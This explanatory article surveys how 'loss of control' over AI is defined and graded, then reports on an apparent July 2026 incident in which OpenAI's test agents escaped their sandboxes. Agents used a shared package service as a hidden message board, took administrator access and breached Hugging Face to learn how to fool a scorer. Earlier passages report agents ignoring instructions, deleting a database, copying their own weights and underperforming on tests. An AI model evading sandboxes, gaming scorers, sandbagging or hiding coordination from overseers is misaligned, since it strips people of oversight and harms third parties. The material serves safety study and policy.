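# Catastrophic loss of control over advanced AI: what the term means and why some developers treat it as outside acceptable risk

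## What it means to control an AI system

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down a capable AI system. Definitions differ, mainly on whether people could later regain control. Experts also disagree about how likely such a loss is and how bad it could be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries, found that some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed to cause it. Governments and AI companies now write rules about the risk, and several companies have set out in advance what would make them halt work on a model.

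### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm rather than a person adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, so that its next output comes a little closer to the target.

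Bengio and colleagues divide AI development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any task. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on examples of good work in one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Finally, the developer adds filters, an interface and other software, releases the system as a product, and keeps monitoring and updating it.

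A developer chooses the training data and the rewards, and the model's behaviour results from training. No line of code specifies how the model will respond to an awkward request. Developers can test for particular behaviours afterwards, but they cannot fully predict what a model will do.

Control matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, memory and a computer interface, plus the software that connects them (the "scaffolding"). It plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans the next one, with much less help from people.

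A developer can control an AI system in four ways. It can direct the system through training and through standing instructions that the model receives before any user's request. It can modify the system by retraining the model or changing the scaffolding. It can contain the system, for example by cutting off internet access or withholding permission to spend money, and it can shut the system down. All four require the developer to run the model itself. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them, and other people can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored.

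### The control loop

The idea of control as a loop goes back to cybernetics, the study of feedback and communication in machines and living things, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener launched in 1948. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, illustrate it with an office thermostat. Someone wants the room within two degrees of 20°C. The thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the goal, turns the heating up or down, and measures again. The heating also has to be powerful enough for the weather outside, or the room will stay too cold however well the thermostat works.

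In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply a method from safety engineering to AI. The method, developed by Nancy Leveson, explains accidents as failures of control rather than only as the result of broken components. Their basic control loop has four parts: a controller (the people in charge), an actuator (whatever carries their commands), a controlled process (the system that contains the AI) and a sensor (whatever reports back). For a company that runs an AI service, the actuator might be the channel it uses to send new standing instructions, replace the model or trigger an emergency shutdown.

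Each part can fail in its own way.

- **The controller's rules.** Safety rules may be missing, vague, out of date or too slow for a system that acts faster than people do. Or the people in charge may know that they ought to switch the system off and refuse to, because revenue or a vital service depends on it.
- **The controller's understanding.** Operators may think that training rewarded one thing when it rewarded something slightly different. They may also underestimate the system and guard it too lightly, or overestimate it and rely on it for work beyond its ability.
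- **The actuator.** A command can arrive late or go missing. Barrett and colleagues include the case of an AI that manipulates the authentication check, so that the real operator looks like an impostor.
- **The controlled process.** The command arrives and the AI does not carry it out.
- **The sensor.** Feedback can be partial, late or wrong, and an AI that pursues goals of its own might tamper with it.

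The method also identifies four ways a command can cause harm: nobody gives it when it is needed, someone gives it when it is not, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to cause particular trouble with AI because people and machines operate at different speeds. They also cite Leveson's observation that control tends to weaken before it fails. Organisations grow complacent after a quiet period, operators' understanding of the system becomes outdated, and then an ordinary event exposes several weaknesses at once.

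This is a checklist for finding weak points, and it does not include estimates of how often any of them fails. Barrett and colleagues restrict it to systems already in operation under human controllers. Their example, an intelligence agency whose AI agents scan chats for bomb threats, is hypothetical. They leave open whether the approach would work for a system more intelligent than its operators.

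Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as being able to "set and get goals". They argue that people should worry more about losing control over outcomes, such as a reliable food supply, than about losing control over a machine. Control in this sense comes in degrees, and it always belongs to a particular person or group at a particular level. For example, a department can lose control of a project while the company as a whole is fine. The drawback of this definition is that it covers a great deal. Their examples of AI at odds with its owner's goals include an airline chatbot that gave discounts against company policy. Laws and company policies mostly use the narrower sense, control over the AI system itself.

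### A coding agent that ignores an instruction

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a company's billing software without changing the database settings. The test later passes, but the record of changed lines shows that the agent edited those settings.

The fault lies in the controlled process, here the agent, which received a command and did not carry it out. The actuator worked, because the instruction reached the agent. The sensor also worked, because the software recorded every change independently of the agent and the programmer looked. Of the reasons Barrett and colleagues give for this kind of failure, a difference in priorities fits best, because the agent put passing the test ahead of obeying the restriction. The programmer's understanding was also slightly wrong, since it included the belief that a written instruction would be enough. Most failures in Barrett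 and colleagues' analysis likewise involve more than one part of the loop.

Getting control back takes a few minutes. The programmer undoes the edit, makes the settings file read-only and runs the agent again, or closes the session and does the job by hand. None of these steps depends on what the agent does next, and the damage is reversible.

Small changes to the story make recovery harder. If the programmer reads only the agent's own summary, and the summary leaves out the edit, the sensor has failed and the error may go unnoticed for months. If the agent can change the live billing system at three in the morning, the correction comes after the customers' bills have gone out. In the most extreme case, the agent has copied its own weights to outside servers, and closing the session stops only one copy. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that models could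 not reliably complete key steps of such copying, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model given the opportunity did copy to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The coding agent was able to leave the settings alone, so its failure was one of propensity. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks and could produce the best allocation, but keeps producing a worse one because it has a bias about age or gender.

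Bengio and colleagues argue that for loss of control to occur, an AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. A developer who is unsure about a model's propensities can therefore still lower the risk by limiting what the model can access.

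Uncertainty is normal because propensities are hard to measure. Romero and colleagues wrote scoring guides for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, each on a scale from −3 to +3, and had an AI model generate test questions to match. A second AI model then judged which range of the scale each question corresponded to, without seeing the intended answer. Its range matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This checked only the questions and did not measure any AI system's propensities. Capability tests are more established, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

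Researchers call a system misaligned when one of its propensities conflicts with what developers or users intend. This can happen when developers train the system toward a badly chosen target. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

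Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but people can also lose control without it. Someone might deliberately instruct a system to escape human control. Or people might hand over one decision after another until they no longer control anything important, which Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control.

### Oversight and misuse

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary. Someone can have one of these abilities without the other, so it is clearer to use "oversight" for seeing and judging what a system does, and "control" for being able to change or stop it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes the same distinction between "epistemic access" (enough knowledge to recognise a risk) and "causal power" (the means to do something about it). It says an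 effective overseer needs both, as well as a clear head and the motivation to do the job properly.

A person can have oversight of an AI system without control over it, or the reverse. An engineer who can watch an agent's activity but has no authority to stop it has oversight but no control. A manager who has an off switch but no records of what the agent has done has control without oversight, and will probably press the switch too late or for no reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) adds that a reviewer also needs time, and warns that without these conditions approval becomes largely a formality. Gaube and colleagues worry most about arrangements that make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving that person the power to prevent it, because everyone else then believes that a human is in control.

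Misuse is different from loss of control. A criminal who gets a model to write malicious software is in control of it, and the harm comes from the model doing as it is told. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat malicious use as one class of risk and put loss of control in another, under malfunctions. Screening users and refusing dangerous requests helps against misuse but does little about an agent that acts against the wishes of an honest user. The two classes overlap when someone sets a system loose on purpose, which begins as misuse and becomes loss of control once that person can no longer call the system back.

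### From Turing to the Bletchley Declaration

The worry is about as old as the computer. Bengio and colleagues list Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good and Wiener among the founding figures of computing who raised it. For decades it remained mostly a subject for scholars. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell devoted a book to it, *Human Compatible*. In Chin and colleagues' summary, Russell sees the central problem as matching a machine's objectives to human values, not the machine's intelligence.

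Governments discussed the problem of controlling AI in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The summit's declaration listed problems of control, along with misuse and cybersecurity, among the risks of the most capable AI. The summit also commissioned the series of scientific reviews that includes Bengio and colleagues' report.

### What a frontier safety framework is

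By the time of the summit, some companies had begun to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangers a developer tests its models for and what it does if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. In May 2024, at a later summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later.

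In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared the twelve policies that existed in December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The policies all aim to keep risk at an acceptable level, but each company decides what level is acceptable. They usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger measures become necessary. Under Amazon's policy, for example, the development team applies appropriate safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold.

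| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Measures to limit harm from released models | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

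A framework is itself a control loop, with the company as the controller. The thresholds set the goal, the tests are the sensor, and safeguards or a halt are the intervention. It can fail in the same places. Test results are misleading if a model performs below its ability, and a company that depends on a model's revenue may hesitate to intervene. Frameworks also differ in the interventions they specify. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for halting a release but not for halting development, and Cohere set conditions for neither.

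Most of the policies focused on what people might do with a model. The most common dangers were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems. Only Naver and xAI listed loss of control by name. Several others covered parts of it under different headings: misalignment (Google DeepMind), models that copy themselves (Magic) and advanced autonomy (Microsoft). Meta's policy covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but Chin and colleagues, writing in July 2026, cite a newer Meta document that addresses loss of control directly.

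## How loss of control is defined and graded

Frontier safety frameworks cover loss of control under several headings, and laws and scientific reviews define it differently. In 2025 a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) discuss the case in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The incident was a loss of control on a literal reading of the European Union's definition, but not on the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people easily regained control of the agent.

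The table below compares seven wordings. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is the previous edition of the review that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026. The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that scientists, companies and government institutes drew up in Singapore. It has two versions, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The 2025 version mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted here from Barrett and colleagues, lists loss of control among the risks developers must assess. Chin and colleagues quote the definition by RAND, an American research institute. The last wording comes from the *Artificial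 Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025.

| Definition | Core wording | Can people regain control? | How capable is the system? | Is failed oversight enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | AI operates "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | No clear way back | General-purpose | No |
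| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible" | At extreme cost, or not at all | General-purpose | No |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Not specified | General-purpose (the scope of the Code) | No |
| *Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | Advanced AI, "such as AGI", operates outside human control | No clear way back | Advanced, for example AGI | No |
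| *Singapore Consensus*, 2026 | The same, without the mention of AGI | No clear way back | Advanced | No |
| RAND, 2025 | "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with possibly catastrophic results | Not specified | Autonomous and general-purpose | Yes, if harm follows |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Any one of seven behaviours, such as breaking an operator's rules | Not specified | Any AI system | Yes, if the AI subverts it |

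### Whether people can regain control

Stix and colleagues noticed that the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" does not settle whether to count cases where recovery is possible but very difficult and expensive. Bengio and colleagues resolved this in 2026 by including cases where regaining control would be extremely costly, though they gave no figure for "extremely costly".

The EU wording has no condition about recovery, and the word "reliably" makes it broad enough to cover any agent that a user can't count on to follow instructions. Besides the deleted database, Stix and colleagues mention OpenAI's Operator, which bought a product without asking when its user had only wanted to know the cheapest option. They doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases. One reason is that the concrete scenarios in the research literature are all far more damaging. The other is that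 the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which under the Code has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The second reason is stronger, since what researchers choose to write about is weak evidence of what a regulator meant.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how analysts might detect loss of control from public information, quotes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under this definition, an operator has lost control when they can no longer prevent or limit unwanted outcomes, or return the system to "a previous safe state". This is easier to test because engineers can rehearse a return to a safe state before they need one.

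Without such a condition, the term can, on the broadest reading, cover events as small as a chatbot getting around one of its own restrictions. A policy specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called the term "poorly defined to date". *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, explicitly excludes single instances of unsanctioned behaviour in controlled tests and reserves the term for situations in which people cannot steer a capable, misaligned system away from harm.

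### How capable the system must be

In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues list abilities in an AI that would contribute to loss of control, such as carrying out plans independently, inferring what people believe, deceiving and persuading them, evading monitoring, and making copies of itself. Neither edition sets a minimum level of intelligence, and experts do not agree on which combination of these abilities would be enough.

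The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* dropped the earlier mention of AGI. This changed the emphasis more than the scope, because the earlier phrase "such as AGI" did not exclude weaker systems. The surrounding text now pays more attention to existing agents, including some that earn cryptocurrency to cover their running costs. It reports fears that some AI systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace", but judges current capabilities insufficient for loss of control.

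Other definitions vary more widely in how capable the AI must be. Stix and colleagues found some authors who use the term only for AI more intelligent than people, or only for superintelligence. Stuart Russell's definition requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" has no capability condition and applies to any model, program or tool in the field of AI. It lists seven behaviours, and only the last, unpredictable behaviour, has to be harmful to humanity. Another is operating beyond the scope that designers or operators intended, which, taken literally, includes a shopping assistant that starts giving cooking advice.

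This broad definition would cause far fewer problems in the bill than in a rule that required a developer to halt, because the bill attaches no penalty to a loss-of-control scenario. The Department of Energy would collect data on how likely such a scenario is in the largest systems, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part or for releasing a system without taking part.

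The definitions also differ in how they treat gradual loss of control. Both versions of the Singapore Consensus include people passively ceding control, and the 2026 version describes how AI systems might slowly accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. Bengio and colleagues limit their section on loss of control to AI that actively undermines human control, and cover passive loss partly in a discussion of human autonomy.

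### Whether failed oversight is enough

RAND's definition starts from a failure of oversight. Stix and colleagues found the same emphasis in a METR definition, and Meta's newer policy also focuses on the company's ability to understand and oversee its systems. Part of the difference is only in wording. RAND refers to oversight that fails to "constrain" an AI, so its "oversight" evidently includes the power to intervene.

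If oversight means only seeing and judging, it differs substantially from control. Suppose an agent disables the logs that record its actions, and the company notices an hour later. During that hour nobody could see what the agent was doing, but anyone with the right password could have switched it off. This would count as loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, since subverting an oversight mechanism is one of its seven behaviours. It would not meet the Safety Report's definition, because the agent never left human control.

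A definition that combines seeing and steering comes from Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They place loss of control at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They start from four kinds of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished:

- **Explicit control:** the system follows orders to the letter.
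- **Implicit control:** it interprets orders with common sense.
- **Intention-based control:** it works out what the person wants and does that.
- **Delegated control:** it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for an order.

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control. They set aside explicit control because literal obedience can be dangerous, and delegated control because people have then already handed over the decisions. A system that is merely unpredictable meets their definition, but predictability is a demanding test, since developers cannot fully predict today's models either. In their study, they consider only systems that seek power and resist correction, which would be the hardest to recover from.

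### Apollo's review of 130 works

Stix and colleagues first looked at how other industries use the term, but found little help there. In aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its flight path, in car safety a vehicle swerving off the driver's course, and in the nuclear industry either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. They then turned to the concrete AI disasters that researchers have described, reviewing 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and applying three filters.

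1. The work had to contain a scenario. A detailed story would do, and so would a detailed argument about how an AI system could cause a particular outcome.
2. The scenario had to fit at least one of four definitions, which were those of the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Forty scenarios passed. Most of the works never used the term "loss of control", so this took some judgement.
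3. The outcome had to be concrete enough for the reviewers to estimate its cost in dollars. Twelve scenarios passed.

The second filter probably excluded few stories about misbehaving AI, because a story had to match only one definition and the bill's is so broad. The third filter excluded 28 of the 40, which Stix and colleagues take as a sign that the field needs more detailed scenarios.

Of the twelve that remained, four end in human extinction, two in an engineered pandemic and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others involve a large war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. For half of the twelve, the reviewers found a published cost estimate for the same or a very similar disaster. For the rest, they made their own rough calculations, assuming that events took place in the United States when the text gave no clear location.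 They concede that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

### A dollar scale for disasters

Apollo's classification uses two measures, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and any process it has started. Persistence does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

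Stix and colleagues use economic cost to stand in for both. Worse disasters generally cost more, and harm that is hard to interrupt lasts longer, which also raises the cost. Studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions support the link between duration and cost. They convert each estimate into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The score is the base-10 logarithm of the loss in dollars, divided by 14.740 (the logarithm of 550 trillion) and multiplied by 100. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that produces it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. A loss of $1.4 billion has a logarithm of 9.146 and scores about 62, while a loss of $1 trillion has a logarithm of 12 and scores about 81.

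| Loss | Logarithm | Score | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 8.00 | 54 | US threshold for a national-level flood or earthquake |
| $1.4 billion | 9.15 | 62 | Apollo's lower boundary for loss of control |
| $30 billion | 10.48 | 71 | Least costly of the twelve scenarios |
| $1 trillion | 12.00 | 81 | Worked example |
| $550 trillion | 14.74 | 100 | Top of the scale |

Every tenfold increase in cost adds 6.8 points to the score. The scale has to compress large differences to fit all twelve scenarios on one graph, but this makes the worst outcomes look closer together than they are. The cost at a score of 100 is 550 times the cost at a score of 81.

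Stix and colleagues use the $1.4 billion line to separate the lowest of three classes from the other two. The figure comes from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted an event as nationally significant if it caused losses of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and several other hazards, or $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted the higher threshold for inflation.

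- **Deviation** covers events below the line, which are easy to contain. The deleted database and the unwanted purchase belong here.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the twelve scenarios fall into this class. In one of them, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, although the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
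- **Strict loss of control** covers events that are permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The other four scenarios fall here.

In the rest of their report, Stix and colleagues apply the term "loss of control" only to the Bounded and Strict classes. They argue there that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control.

### What the scale leaves out

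The twelve scenarios offer little support for drawing the lower line at $1.4 billion. The least costly one comes to $30 billion, so any line below that would have sorted them the same way. Stix and colleagues infer from the gap that researchers do not use "loss of control" for small incidents. But they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and such works are unlikely to describe an incident as small as a deleted database. Stix and colleagues also found no accepted figure for an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and they call their own upper boundary illustrative.

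A more serious weakness, which Stix and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not measure persistence separately from severity. The scenarios rarely included enough detail to estimate the cost of persistence on its own, so they used the same dollar estimate for both. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and all twelve points lie on a diagonal line, so the second axis adds no information.

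This matters because a harm's severity and persistence can differ. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without making the internet collapse. A single cost figure cannot show that they are highly persistent but only moderately severe. Stix and colleagues believe that the two measures roughly coincide for the scenarios they plotted, but nobody can check this without a separate measure of persistence. Uuk and colleagues summarise the Bounded class as high in severity and low in persistence. That is a reasonable description of the idea, but nobody can confirm it from Apollo's numbers.

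A grade based on damage also comes late. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when they lost control, and the damage may not have appeared yet. An incident that looks like a Deviation at first could be the start of something much larger.

### Extremely costly or impossible to reverse

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on the 2026 Safety Report's definition with a scheme based on what responders can still do about an incident. It separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Extremely costly incidents call for a response plan, but when recovery is impossible, only work done in advance is useful.

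Gruetzemacher then divides the extremely costly incidents by cause. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally works against human control. An accidental incident results from how systems and institutions work together. For example, people might depend on AI for so long that they lose essential skills, or many AI agents might interact too fast for anyone to intervene. An adversary adapts to the response, so responders need planned, escalating measures. Accidental incidents involve no adversary, so automatic circuit-breakers can work, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Both kinds of response have three classes of severity.

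| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the AI, using other AI systems against it | Automatic off switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries, disconnecting infrastructure at borders |

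Gruetzemacher has responders contain an adversary, then remove the threat before restoring normal service. If an AI system has left dormant copies of itself on other machines, lifting the containment restrictions too early would let the threat return.

The line between extremely costly and impossible can also move. Physical off switches at power stations, or hardware that won't run without a person's cryptographic authorisation, could turn an otherwise irreversible incident into one that people can end at great cost. The same AI system could fall into either category, depending on what people had prepared. The "impossible" category also differs from Apollo's Strict class as it appears on the graph, where all four scenarios end in extinction. Gruetzemacher expects some irreversible losses to leave people alive but permanently marginalised.

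The scheme is a planning framework and has not yet been tested in a real emergency. Its main difficulty is that responders would have to decide quickly whether an AI was working against them and whether recovery was still possible. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of scope, but holds that a response should still work when both are poor. That is plausible for an automatic off switch, which does little harm if it trips by mistake, but much less so for Class 2, where a government that mistook an accident for an attack might cut off electricity to millions of people.

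### Grading the warning signs

Other schemes try to grade loss of control before any damage occurs. The Institute for Security and Technology uses warning levels from 0 to 5. *Signals in the Noise* contrasts this graded approach with older writing, including Russell's, which mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either crosses or doesn't.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a score for the model itself. The researchers compared models' scores with how often they failed in contained simulations, which covered four kinds of failure: developing abilities beyond what people authorised, undermining other AI systems to gain an advantage, pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply, and cooperating with other models to get around restrictions. Nobody can safely stage a real loss of control, so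 even a perfect match would show only that the score predicts simulated failures.

Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence from 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. If a study received even one rating of "insufficient", they classed its evidence as speculative.

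They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a judgement about the quality and direction of the evidence that implies no particular probability. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, while the two studies of autonomous replication had opposing results. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, but more generous scoring could have reversed that result. The result is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Bengio and colleagues that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, perhaps partly because tests cannot easily distinguish self-knowledge from memorised facts.

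All the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and no study gave strong evidence that its findings would hold outside the laboratory. For the most dangerous abilities, that evidence may never improve, because a responsible researcher will not give a model a realistic chance to escape.

### Losing control without an AI gaining it

Chin and colleagues, who focus on control over outcomes, object that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. AI can cause this just by making the world harder to manage.

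One of their examples is a court that receives large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence. The AI models did what their users asked, so nobody has lost control of them. But if there is more material than judges and clerks can examine, the court can no longer do its job. In cybernetic terms, the court lacks "requisite variety", or enough capacity to cope with the disturbances around it. A company can lose control in a similar way if its staff rely on AI for so long that they forget how to do the work themselves.

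None of the definitions in the table clearly covers the overwhelmed court. Some come closer to covering the forgotten skills, which could count as passively ceding control under the Singapore Consensus definition and as an accidental incident under Gruetzemacher's. Chin and colleagues criticise Apollo's report for discussing loss of control at length without defining control. They also cite a more radical objection, that people never had control over AI and so cannot lose it.

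Chin and colleagues have found a real gap, but a definition wide enough to cover it would be hard to use in a safety policy. Faking evidence usually counts as misuse rather than loss of control. They also accept that loss of control in their sense has been possible for a long time. A developer can test whether a model resists being shut down before releasing it, but there is no comparable test for how millions of users, with models from dozens of companies, will affect the courts.

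## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026: was it loss of control?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers saw the attack as the first real case of a danger researchers had long worried about. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack predictable and dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction.

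Most of the facts come from two reports of 26 August 2026, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. For METR's report, two of its staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. OpenAI chose the period under study and could redact non-public information. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

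### An exam with impossible questions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives the agent a weakness in a piece of software, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability.

Many of the tasks were impossible, which neither OpenAI nor the test's creators had intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. An agent given an impossible task could give up or look for another way to pass. The main model in the incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

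Each agent ran in a sandbox, a computing environment that was meant to be cut off from the other agents and the open internet. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software packages, and agents discovered they could leave notes for one another there. They had started doing this during training, two months before the attack.

| Date, 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
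|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One agent left a note asking others for a file, and others began leaving notes of their own | No known response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
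| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic crashed the service | OpenAI found the compromise, switched to a clean copy of the service and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | New agents set up new message boards, reached the internet and found Hugging Face login credentials that were publicly exposed | OpenAI had not noticed yet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
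| 16–17 July | The attack on Hugging Face was over | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

In the control loop, the sensor worked at least twice, but the people who could have intervened did not act on what it showed. The responders on 27 June had linked the activity to an improvised message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the board existed.

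How OpenAI discovered the attack is disputed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's report says that its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day after finding stolen credentials among the agents' files. In both accounts, OpenAI did not understand the attack until about a week after it began.

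### What 700 agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on 7 July. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some of those agents passed on parts of theirs. Recruiters persuaded agents that had almost used up their computing budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results but might help the rest. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds dropped other projects and joined in. About 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at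 least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined.

METR concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer they expected to face. Early accounts had said they were looking for the answers to the test, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

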